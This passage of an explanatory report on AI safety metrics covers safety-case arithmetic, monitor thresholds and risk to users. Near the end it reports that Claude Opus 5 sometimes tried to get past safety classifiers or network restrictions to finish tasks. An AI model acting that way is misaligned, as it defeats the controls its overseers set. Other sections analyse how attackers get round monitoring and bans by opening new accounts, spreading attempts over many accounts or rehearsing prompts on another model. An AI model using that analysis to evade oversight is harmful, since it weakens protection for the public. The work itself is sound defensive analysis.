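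The third way is to extrapolate from elicitation probabilities, which engineers in 1993 did not have. Littlewood and Strigini note that conventional software has no measure of stress comparable to the strain a bridge shows before it breaks, so a correct result does not show how near the program came to failing. For a language model, the elicitation probability $p$ is such a measure. A test in which the highest $p$ is one in a billion is more reassuring than a test in which it is one in ten, even if neither produced a harmful output.

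Even so, extending the line relies on an assumption about prompts that nobody has tested. Butler and Finelli warn that experiments can refute a reliability model where failures are common enough to observe, but can't confirm it where they are too rare. The same applies to the forecasts. They have worked over a factor of 100 or 1,000, so they are a useful warning when the line points upwards, but they are weak support for a claim of one failure in a trillion.

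### When failures arrive together

Correlation between failures doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it can greatly change the other figures. Suppose deployment D averages 100 independent failures a year. Deployment E also averages 100, but it normally has none. Each year there is a 1% chance that someone publishes a prompt that causes a failure half the time, and 20,000 people copy it.

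| Quantity, per year | Deployment D | Deployment E |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one failure | nearly 100% | 1% |
| Chance of more than 1,000 failures | practically 0% | 1% |

E is about 100 times as safe when judged by the at-least-once probability. But a company that could deal with 100 failures in a year might be unable to cope with 10,000 in a week. If there is such a limit, the developer should also state the probability of exceeding it. The developer can't estimate that probability from a year without failures, because E will have no failures in 99 years out of 100.

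Sharing a prompt also changes the population of inputs. Before publication, the prompt may account for one query in ten billion, so it barely affects the average failure rate. Afterwards it accounts for thousands of queries, so the expected number of failures must be calculated from an average $p$ that includes all the copies, which a test on last month's queries can't provide.

An update to the model can have the same effect without any attacker, because every copy changes at once. Suppose a model handles ten billion queries a year and normally fails on one in a billion, which gives ten failures a year. The provider updates the model every month, and each update has a 1% chance of raising the failure rate to one in 100,000 for the week it takes the provider to notice and reverse it. A bad update causes about 1,900 failures. Almost nine years out of ten have no bad update and only about ten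 failures, but the average over many years is about 240 failures a year. Nearly all the expected failures come from bad updates, which a test of the current version cannot reveal.

Repairs carry this risk too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program. Test results for the old version support a claim about the new one only if the developer has reason to think the change did no damage.

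Gradual releases reduce the damage from a bad update. If the provider in the example first sent only 1% of its traffic to each update for a week, a bad one would cause about 19 failures that week instead of 1,900. The provider would normally expect about 0.002 failures in that traffic, so even two or three would be a clear sign that something was wrong.

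## Using the units in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides one broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on something a person can check, such as a test result. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case for a coding agent at a company named RobotCorp. The top claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The next level separates harm through the company's product code from harm by other routes, and the case lists what each step depends on and what could defeat it. The paper argues only that RobotCorp could make the case once it has the controls and the evidence, not that the agent is safe to deploy yet.

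The top claim is about harm over a period because the people who approve a release have to answer for that harm. Testers can't observe the next three months, but they can count harmful outputs per sample, or requests that fail within 100 attempts. The argument therefore has to change units between the evidence and the top claim, and each change needs an assumption from outside the test.

| From | To | What the step assumes |
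|---|---|---|
| Per-sample rate | Worst-of-$n$ rate | The number of attempts, their independence, and the spread among requests |
| Worst-of-$n$ rate | Successful attackers a year | The number of attackers, and that the testers were at least as skilled |
| Successful attackers | Harmful events a year | The chance that an output leads to harm |
| Harmful events a year | Probability over three months | That events are spread evenly over the year |
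| Harm by each route | Harm by any route | That the list of routes is complete |

The last step does not require the two routes to harm to be independent. The chance of harm by at least one of them is never more than the sum of the two chances, so RobotCorp could allow each route 1 in 20,000. It would only have to show that there is no third route.

### A chain with invented numbers

Suppose 50 people a year try to get one dangerous answer each from a model, and each makes 100 attempts. The worst-of-100 rate is 20%, and one in 1,000 of those who succeed goes on to cause harm. All these figures are invented. They give

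$$50 \times 0.20 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 0.01$$

harmful events a year, or one in a century. The 100 attempts don't appear as a factor because the worst-of-100 rate already includes them.

| Change | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| 500 attackers | 0.1 |
| 1,000 attempts each | 0.01 to 0.045 |
| Worst-of-100 rate of 5% | 0.0025 |
| One harmful event per 100 successes | 0.1 |
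| Every attacker has a prompt that works | 0.05 |

The estimated number of events a year is proportional to every figure except the number of attempts. If a fifth of the requests are easy and the rest impossible, the success rate stays at 20% after 900 more attempts. If all requests are equally hard, it rises to 89%. If it follows a power law with the exponent that Schaeffer and colleagues report for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it would rise to about 46%, which means 0.023 events a year.

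The last row shows what happens if the attackers don't work independently. If one of them publishes a prompt that always works, the success rate can rise at most fivefold, from 20% to 100%. The greater danger is that the prompt attracts people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. If it attracts 5,000 of them, the chain gives five harmful events a year.

Suppose the safety case uses a per-sample rate by mistake. If every attempt is equally likely to succeed, a worst-of-100 rate of 20% corresponds to a per-sample rate of about 0.2%. With 0.2% in place of 20%, the chain gives 0.0001 events a year, which is 100 times too low because the per-sample rate covers only one attempt per attacker.

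An error of this size can reverse the decision. At 0.01 events a year, the chance of harm within three months is 0.25%, or 25 times RobotCorp's limit. The mistaken figure gives 1 in 40,000, which is within the limit. Both rates are percentages, so the arithmetic looks equally sound with either one. Writing out the units makes the mistake easier to see: attackers per year, times the share of *attackers* who succeed, times harmful events per successful attacker.

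Counting every harmful output can overstate the risk. Suppose one request in five succeeds on half of all attempts and the others never succeed. The worst-of-100 rate is still 20%, so ten attackers succeed, but the 5,000 attempts now produce 500 harmful outputs. Applying the 1-in-1,000 chance of harm to each output gives 0.5 events a year, which is 50 times too high, because that chance applies to each person who has the answer, however many times they receive it.

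The same chain can be worked backwards from the limit to the required test result. With the other figures unchanged, meeting RobotCorp's limit requires a worst-of-100 rate below 0.8%. About 375 representative requests, each attempted 100 times without success, would support that with 95% confidence. That is 37,500 attempts, whereas showing a one-in-a-trillion failure rate directly would take trillions. The test can be this small because most of the reduction in risk comes from the low number of attackers and the low chance of harm, and neither of those figures comes from a test.

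### A chain that runs through time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds a chain of claims that measures an attacker's effort in time instead of prompts. The top claim is that an AI assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise expected harm, such as deaths or financial damage per year, above a threshold $T$.

The evidence comes from a red team, people whom the developer pays to get past the safeguards. Specialists write a set of harmful requests, and each team member tries to get useful answers to as many as possible. This gives a curve for each person relating the time spent on evasion to the number of requests fulfilled. Team members keep their accounts during the test even if they behave suspiciously, so the developer adds the time they would have lost to a ban, which a separate test measures.

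Clymer and colleagues use "attempt" for a project in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. If there are $a$ such projects a year and each success does damage $D$, the expected damage is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance that a project of length $t$ succeeds and $f(t)$ describes how long novices are willing to continue. Safeguards leave $f$ unchanged and delay success. If a novice needs $r$ requests and could make $Q$ a day without safeguards, the work takes $r/Q$ days. With safeguards it takes $r/Q$ plus the evasion time $E(r)$ that the red team measured. The assistant's contribution to the risk is $R$ minus the damage that novices would do without any assistant. (The paper's formula for that baseline contains the success curve of the unprotected assistant, which must be a slip.)

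As a hypothetical example, suppose a project needs 100 answers and a novice gets five a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards, and evading the safeguards brings that to 80. Suppose also that 30% of novices would continue for 20 days but only 2% would continue for 80, and that one in ten of those who finish succeeds. Then 50 projects a year would lead to an average of 1.5 successes a year without safeguards and 0.1 with them.

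Unlike a worst-of-$n$ rate, this approach doesn't require the developer to guess how many prompts an attacker will send, and it lets the red team learn from every refusal. The test is also conservative in one respect, because the developer scores each answer that a team member submits, while a real novice would have to work out alone which answers were correct.

But the result depends heavily on the share of novices who would continue for 80 days, which no red team can measure. If that share is 6% instead of 2%, the risk triples. Clymer and colleagues leave such estimates to experts and call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also list six assumptions, including a fixed number of independent projects a year, and say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative.

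Independence is the hardest of these to defend, since one published jailbreak can help every novice at once. Clymer and colleagues respond by simulating what happens when the safeguards suddenly stop working. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because projects already under way need time to finish. A developer that kept a promise to respond within one month would therefore be in time. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of projects, which is doubtful for the reason given above. The method also suits only slow harms. If a single answer could cause harm within a day, one month would be far too long, and the paper leaves such cases open.

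### Per demand, per hour or per flight

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, chooses the unit of a safety claim by how often a system has to act. An emergency shutdown valve may wait years for its first emergency, so the standard limits the probability that it fails on demand. A system that works constantly has a limit on dangerous failures per hour. Intertek (2026), a testing company, gives the ranges for the standard's four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest:

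| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

The dividing line between low and high demand is one demand a year. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that a fault in a rarely used system can stay hidden and does no harm until somebody needs the system, while a fault in a constantly used one may cause an accident directly.

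The standard also has its own way to convert units. According to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, an engineer can find the limit per demand by dividing the tolerable rate of accidents by the rate of demands. If one accident in 10,000 years is tolerable and an emergency occurs every ten years, the system may fail in one emergency out of 1,000. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) expresses the same limit as a risk reduction, so a level 3 system has to reduce the number of accidents by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

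Switching units can make a requirement much stricter even when a device is needed slightly less often. Analog Devices' *Hardware Reliability Metrics* describes a device that runs for 20 years without a check. If it faces slightly more than one demand a year, level 3 allows almost one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. If it faces slightly less than one, the average chance that it is already broken must stay below 0.1%, which requires a failure rate about nine times lower. A developer who is free to choose between two such units can choose the easier limit.

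Aviation counts failures per flight hour because an aircraft is exposed to danger throughout a flight. Applying any of these units to AI systems takes some thought.

For a chatbot, the natural unit is the query, since harm starts with an output and the developer knows how many queries arrive. An hourly rate would be ambiguous because one system serves millions of people at once. Suppose five million people are using it at any moment, and the limit is one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. The limit allows a failure every two hours if those are hours of individual use, but only one in about 1,100 years if they are hours of operation for the whole service.

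An agent that works for days can do damage at any point without a new request, so failures per hour suit it better than failures per task. At one failure per 10,000 hours, a one-hour task goes wrong 0.01% of the time and a 72-hour task 0.7% of the time. A rate per task from tests on short tasks would hide this difference. But a faster model takes more actions in an hour, so the developer should also report the number of actions per hour. If mistakes build up during a long task, the failure rate won't be constant, and the developer can only detect the change with tests that last as long as the real work.

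For a safeguard that rarely has to act, such as a filter against requests about weapons, the right measure is the probability of failure on demand. The filter can fail because it is out of order when a request arrives, for example after a faulty update, or because it is working but misses the request. If it breaks once in 1,000 days and staff check it every ten days, it stays broken for about five days each time, and these outages alone let through 0.5% of requests. Daily checks would reduce that to 0.05%.

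In the second case the comparison with machinery breaks down, because a fire doesn't come back a hundred times with different wording. A *demand* on the filter should therefore mean everything one attacker does, and the probability of failure on demand is then the worst-of-$n$ rate. In the invented chain it is 20%, too high for even the lowest level of the standard. Somebody who counted each attempt as a demand would get 0.2% and place the same safeguards in level 2. (With 50 attackers a year, the standard would switch to failures per hour. Ten successful attackers a year is about one per 900 hours, which is also far too many for level 1.)

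### What the developers' frameworks fix

The leading developers' published frameworks describe when a model is safe enough to release, but their main texts give no maximum failure rate in any of these units.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (in the version effective July 2026) covers misuse of models that can help with known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This describes a change in probability per attacker, but gives no starting probability or time period. If a model raised someone's yearly chance of success from one in a million to three in a million, the chance would triple but rise by only two in a million, and "significantly" could refer to either the ratio or the difference. For more advanced weapons, the policy says that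 even well-resourced groups should be unlikely to "reliably" jailbreak models. That standard suits projects that need many answers from a model, but it would be too weak if a single answer were enough to cause harm.

The policy also requires regular risk reports. Anthropic says on its website that these "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the policy doesn't prescribe which unit to use.

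Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to naming a unit. It defines its critical capability levels for misuse by "additional expected harm at severe scale", and requires a safety case for any model that reaches a critical level. Before release, safeguards must reduce the increase in the likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level", for which the framework gives no figure. The assessment includes the scale of the deployment, as it should if the unit is expected harm. Google admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

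OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) precisely defines the size of the harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. OpenAI sets a measure and a threshold for each safeguard, but the main text gives no example of a threshold. A critic complains in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the document in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still applied the existing framework's highest cybersecurity threshold.

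Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies should assess and reduce large-scale risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company does this, and also covers a Californian law. It includes risks of a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of most of these risks, but the tiers it uses to judge a model describe what the model can do, such as finding unknown security flaws without human help. The summary sets a threshold for the size of an incident, but doesn't give a maximum probability or the period it would cover.

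Anyone writing a safety case under any of these frameworks therefore has to choose the unit. Two companies could both conclude that their risk is acceptable when one means a low rate per query and the other means a low expected number of deaths per year.

### Whether to put a number on it

A safety case can reasonably leave the numbers out, because they can make the result look more accurate than it is. In the invented chain, suppose the true values could be higher or lower than the estimates by a factor of five for the number of attackers, two for the worst-of-100 rate, and ten for the chance of harm. If these errors are independent, the estimate of 0.01 events a year is uncertain by a factor of about 18, giving a range from 0.0006 to 0.18. Measuring the worst-of-100 rate perfectly would reduce that factor only to 17. Careful testing would therefore do almost nothing to justify the accuracy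 that "0.01 events a year" implies.

Multiplying cautious estimates compounds the caution, so they don't solve the problem. If the author takes the worst value for each of the three figures, the chain gives one harmful event a year, 100 times the central estimate. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations of this kind risk "crying wolf".

Very small risk estimates are also hard to support because the argument behind them may be wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that RobotCorp's argument contains a serious mistake, and that the agent would then have a 10% chance of causing harm. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit in the top claim. Few people who write safety cases could honestly say they are more than 99% sure of every step.

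When the possible harm is extreme, multiplying probability by severity may not work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, so even a negligible chance of one gives an infinite risk. The calculation then can't distinguish a good safeguard from a bad one. The paper recommends the principle from British safety regulation that a risk has to be "as low as reasonably practicable". The developer can then argue about whether any further protection would be worth its cost, though a risk can pass that test and still be too high.

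Yet leaving out the numbers also hides mistakes. The hundredfold error in the chain is visible only because the figures are written out. "Attackers are unlikely to succeed" fairly describes both 0.2% and 20%, and a reader can't tell which the author meant. Clymer and colleagues argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and they are right about the analysis behind a decision.

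The worst choice is a number without a unit, because nobody can multiply it by traffic or compare it with a test result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying its likelihood, its severity and how hard it is to detect. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, a rare disaster that nobody would notice in time gets the same score, 16, as a frequent disaster that is easy to spot.

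A developer should therefore write out the whole chain, give a range for each figure, and mark which figures come from tests and which from judgement. If the top claim holds across the ranges, the developer can state it as a number. RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 10,000 would fail this check with the figures used here. When a claim fails, a qualitative one is more honest, but it still needs units. For example, an outsider could test both halves of the claim "A novice working alone would need at least two months to get past the safeguards, and we can close a known gap within one."

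## Setting monitoring thresholds

A developer that promises to close known gaps within a month must first find them, and after release it relies largely on monitoring to do so. A monitor here is a classifier that scores traffic for signs of harm and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless traffic, causing false alarms. The false-alarm rate depends on whether the developer counts exchanges (one user message and the model's reply), conversations or accounts.

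### One threshold, three false-alarm rates

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, and its errors are independent.

| Unit | Exchanges | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 1 | 0.05% |
| Conversation | 40 | 2% |
| Account, over a year | 1,000 | 39% |

To keep the last figure at 1%, the developer would need a false-alarm rate of 0.001% per exchange, which is 50 times lower.

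In practice the errors are not independent, because they fall mostly on people whose harmless work resembles harmful work. Suppose 1% of users study biology and have 5% of their exchanges falsely flagged, while nobody else has any flagged. The average false-flag rate is still 0.05%, but each of the biology users sees about 50 false flags a year. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested classifiers against chemical-weapons content and found that wrong refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

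Some monitors also score units smaller than an exchange. A streaming classifier checks the text as the model writes it and stops the output once the score passes the threshold, so a long answer has more chances of a false alarm than a short one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token can't stop a whole answer.

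### Four published rates in four units

Both papers come from Anthropic. Constitutional Classifiers learn from examples that a language model generates from written lists of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic has published rates for two generations of these classifiers, for the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and for its internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5.

| System | Rate | Unit | What it counts |
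|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 0.38 points | Conversations | Extra refusals |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2026 | 0.05% | Queries | All refusals by the classifiers |
| Claude Fable 5 safeguards | Under 5% | Sessions | Sessions in which the safeguards act |
| Claude Opus 5 monitoring | Under 0.01% | Monitored completions | The model's own attempts to get round restrictions |

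Sharma and colleagues measured a 0.38% refusal rate on 5,000 conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.05% on queries over a month of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues describe their rate as substantially lower, but the two systems could be equally strict, because at 0.05% per query, a conversation with eight exchanges has a 0.4% chance of at least one refusal. In a fairer comparison from the same 2026 paper, a rebuilt version of the older system refused 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the improvement about a third rather than more than sevenfold.

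Developers usually set a threshold by deciding how many false alarms they will accept, then catching as much harm as they can within that limit. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within several limits, including a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points in false positives on multi-turn WildChat queries. Thresholds set on one dataset may produce a different refusal rate on other traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set both a rebuilt older system and a newer design to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on Anthropic's own traffic the older system refused 0.073% and the newer one 0.038%.

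The 2025 paper's best-known figures, "thousands of hours" of red teaming and "0.38%", belong to different systems. The red team spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) attacking a prototype, and no report drew sufficiently detailed answers to all ten test questions. That prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The 0.38 figure, which is in percentage points, comes from a later system that covered only chemical weapons and was tested with automated attacks instead of by the human red team.

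In the 2026 paper, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the newer system over 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if the attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. On the rebuilt older system, they had found 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, we would expect 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and would see one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The result therefore suggests an improvement but doesn't establish one. The attempts are also not independent, because a red-teamer may spend thousands of them developing a single attack.

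When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, requests that its classifiers linked to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. If a session had 40 exchanges and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to 0.13% of exchanges. The 5% figure is not a false-alarm rate, because it includes correct flags as well as flags on requests that the company expects to be harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers have a deliberate safety margin that catches requests that are "probably benign".

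Later updates narrowed these safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model in tests, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding product. The second figure is an average count, so it could fall by 60% with no change in the share of sessions affected, for example if every affected session went from five interventions to two. Part of the drop also comes from a policy change, since Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 was not.

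The Opus 5 figure measures the model's behaviour on internal traffic. Anthropic found that the model occasionally tried to get past safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish a task. Such a rate includes only the attempts the monitor caught, so the true rate could be higher.

### Why nearly all alarms can be false

Suppose a service handles ten million exchanges a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. It raises about 5,000 false alarms and nine correct flags, so about one flag in 560 is correct. Catching the tenth harmful exchange would hardly change that ratio. Most flags are wrong because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by a million to one. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

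Whether 5,000 false alarms a day are acceptable depends on what follows a flag. With automatic blocking, each false alarm deprives a user of one answer, or only lowers its quality if a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic's main developer interface, for example, blocks flagged Fable 5 requests by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose to have another model answer. These losses may be acceptable for stopping nine dangerous outputs, but they are more serious for agents that make many calls to finish one task. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, an agent that needs 1,000 calls would hit at least one wrong block in 39% of its tasks.

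Human review of all 5,000 flags, at five minutes each, would take about 417 hours, so more than 50 people would spend their working day looking for the nine correct flags. Another automatic stage can reduce this work. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept eight of the nine correct flags, reviewers would have 58 flags to read, which would take about five hours.

Cunningham and colleagues also use two stages, but to save computation. A probe that needs little compute reads the model's internal activations and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two scores together determine whether the system refuses. The probe can flag that much because a wrong flag at this stage only uses extra compute. The pairing also improved accuracy. On red-team data, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and the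 probe and classifier together worked better than the two classifiers together.

Banning every account after its first flag would be indefensible because, in this example, it would remove up to 5,000 innocent accounts a day. Yet bans are the most effective response to an attacker who keeps trying.

### How a ban changes the worst-of-n rate

Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding unseen and a 5% chance of getting the account banned before it succeeds. Otherwise nothing happens and the attacker tries again. Only a success or a ban ends the series, and successes account for 0.5 of every 5.5 endings. The attacker's eventual chance of success is therefore 0.5/5.5, or about 9%. If $s$ is the chance of an unseen success and $d$ the chance of a ban, the chance of success within $n$ attempts is

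$$\frac{s}{s+d}\left[1-(1-s-d)^n\right]$$

| Attempts allowed | No monitoring | With bans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 22% | 8.5% |
| 200 | 63% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 9.1% |

This monitor catches only one attempt in 20, but it still greatly limits a persistent attacker because the average account lasts only about 18 attempts. It has little effect on someone who would have stopped after ten. The success rates within 200 attempts in Anthropic's system cards assume that the attacker gets to make all 200.

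The developer can limit wrongful bans by requiring several flags before banning a user. For the next table, I assume that the monitor flags 5% of an attacker's attempts and 0.05% of an ordinary user's exchanges, and that flags are independent.

| Flags before a ban | Attacker eventually succeeds | Ordinary users banned within 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 39% |
| 2 | 17% | 9% |
| 3 | 25% | 1.4% |
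| 5 | 38% | 0.02% |

A threshold of three flags looks like a reasonable compromise here, because it cuts wrongful bans by a factor of nearly 30 while raising the attacker's chance by a factor of less than three. But the biology students in the earlier example draw flags on 5% of their exchanges, the same rate as the attacker. No rule that only counts flags can distinguish the students from the attacker, so a person should read the flagged exchanges before closing an account.

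An account-level rule also needs a record of earlier exchanges, or at least of earlier flags. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for traffic on its most capable models partly to find attacks spread over many requests. For Fable 5.1, it now lets eligible business customers go without retention until a new system can store the data under their control.

### When bans stop working

The 9% figure assumes that a ban ends the attack. If the attacker can open a new account after each ban, each account gives them another 9% chance of success. Over ten accounts, the chance of at least one success is 61%, almost the same as the 63% for 200 unmonitored attempts. The protection then depends on how hard it is to get another account.

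If an attacker makes one attempt from each of 200 accounts, banning an account after its attempt doesn't prevent any of the others, so the chance of at least one success remains the full 63%. Anthropic reports that people who copy a model's abilities by collecting its outputs at scale often use thousands of fake accounts. A monitor can detect such an operation as one attacker only if it scores groups of related accounts, which again changes the unit and the false-alarm rate.

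Attempts rehearsed on another model don't appear in the developer's data. Someone who keeps trying a rehearsed prompt, with a 20% chance of succeeding undetected and still a 5% chance of a ban on each attempt, has an 80% chance of getting an answer before being banned. The monitor will record very few attempts by this person.

The timing of detection matters when the first success does the harm. Suppose 1% of attempts produce a harmful output and the monitor detects half of them. If it blocks those outputs as the model writes them, only 0.5% of attempts give the attacker a harmful output, as in the original example. If it detects them an hour later, the ban comes after the attacker already has the output, so the full 1% of attempts succeed and the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding doubles from 9% to 18%.

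Bans protect much better against an attacker who needs many answers. The person with the rehearsed prompt has an 80% chance of getting one answer before a ban but only an 11% chance of getting ten ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$). This supports Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 of making any remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough to detect "before they are used at scale".

### Alerts for a rising failure rate

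A monitor can also show that a model has become less safe, for example after a bad update or after someone publishes a new jailbreak. The developer needs to know how many failures in a day are too many to be due to chance.

The calculation starts with the expected count $\mu$, the normal failure rate multiplied by the day's traffic. If failures are independent and rare, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the alert threshold is the smallest number $c$ for which

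$$\sum_{k=c}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}\le\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of a false alert that the developer will accept each day. The table uses 0.1%, or at most about one false alert in three years.

| Expected failures a day | Alert at | Chance of an alert that day if the rate doubles | If it rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 1 | 6 | 1.7% | 93% |
| 10 | 22 | 36% | nearly 100% |
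| 100 | 133 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A daily check detects a doubling in the rate of a common failure within a day, but it will probably miss even a tenfold rise in the rate of a rare one that day. Counting over a longer period makes an increase easier to detect. If one failure a day is expected, ten daily checks have a 15% chance of detecting a doubled rate. A single check of the ten-day total has a 36% chance and causes fewer false alerts, but the developer may wait ten days for the result. The daily check is still needed to catch a sudden tenfold rise quickly, so it makes sense to run both and split the allowance for false alerts between them.

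The sensitivity of an alert also depends on which events the developer counts. In the service with ten million exchanges, raw flags average about 5,009 a day and vary by about 71 either way by chance. Nine of those flags are correct on average, and that number would have to rise to about 225 before the total crossed its threshold. If the developer counts only flags that reviewers have confirmed, the expected count is nine and the threshold is 21, so a doubling of the expected count has a 27% chance of raising an alert on the first day. Review therefore makes the alert far more sensitive, and it also protects users from wrongful bans.

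Real failure counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, because one person can cause many failures and traffic changes with school terms and news events. If past counts have four times the Poisson variance, the margin above the expected count has to be about twice as wide. With 100 expected failures, this raises the alert threshold from 133 to about 165. Tracking more counts also produces more false alerts. A developer who tracks 1,000 combinations of product, country and topic, each with a 0.1% daily chance of a false alert, should expect up to one false alert a day.

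Changing the monitor can change the number of flags when the traffic hasn't changed, or hide a real change in the traffic. Anthropic says that the classifier it added when it restored access to Fable 5 flags harmless coding requests more often, which would raise the number of flags even if users behaved as before. An update that reduces flags is more dangerous because it can hide an increase in harm. If an update removes 85% of flags, the harm that still triggers flags could become more than six times as common before the total returned to its old level. The developer can avoid this by running the old and new classifiers on the same traffic and calculating a new expected count before switching.

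## Stating the risk to users

A failure rate per exchange helps a developer run its monitors, but users can't easily tell from it how much risk they face. Suppose a chatbot gives one harmful answer per 100,000 exchanges. That rate, 0.001%, looks like zero, and few people know how many exchanges they have in a year. Someone with 20 a day has 7,300 a year, which gives them an expected count of 0.073 harmful answers and a 7% chance of getting at least one. If a billion people use the chatbot this much, they receive 73 million harmful answers a year, or 200,000 a day.

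### One person's risk and the total

The personal figure is for someone deciding whether to use the chatbot, or for a parent or doctor advising them. The figure depends heavily on how much the person uses the chatbot.

| Exchanges a day | Chance of a harmful answer in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 7% |
| 20 | 7% | 52% |
| 200 | 52% | 99.9% |

The total is for people who deal with the consequences, such as regulators, health services and the developer's own support staff. If one in every 1,000 harmful answers sent somebody to hospital, a user with 20 exchanges a day would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 14,000. Many people would accept that risk, but hospitals would have to treat 73,000 extra patients a year.

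Harm per unit of exposure and total harm can also move in opposite directions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) works through a case in which exposure roughly triples while harm per unit of exposure falls to a little over half its previous level. The framework classifies the change as "mitigating", which is fair from a single user's point of view, but total harm rises by about 70%.

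### When use is uneven

The 7% applies only to someone with 20 exchanges a day. Suppose nine users in ten have 2 exchanges a day and the tenth has 182, so the average is still 20. The total remains 73 million, but each light user has a 0.7% chance of a harmful answer in a year and each heavy user has a 49% chance. The heavy users receive 91% of the harmful answers.

Real use also varies from person to person. Teenagers use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, but less than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). One such session is over 12 times the average teenager's daily use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time, so an estimate based on a new user's habits will tend to become too low.

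Harmful answers may also go mostly to a few people who use the model an ordinary amount. If 1% of users receive all of them, each of those users gets about seven a year. The average is still one in 100,000 exchanges, but about 10 million people receive a harmful answer instead of 70 million, and nobody has a 7% risk of receiving one. A product page that gave the average would overstate the risk to 99% of users and understate it to the rest.

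### OpenAI's figures per message and per user

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives figures for the same subject in two units, which developers rarely do. The last column below multiplies each share of users by the 1.2 billion weekly users reported in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026).

| Sign of distress | Share of messages | Share of weekly users | People a week at 1.2 billion users |
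|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.05% (wider definition) | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
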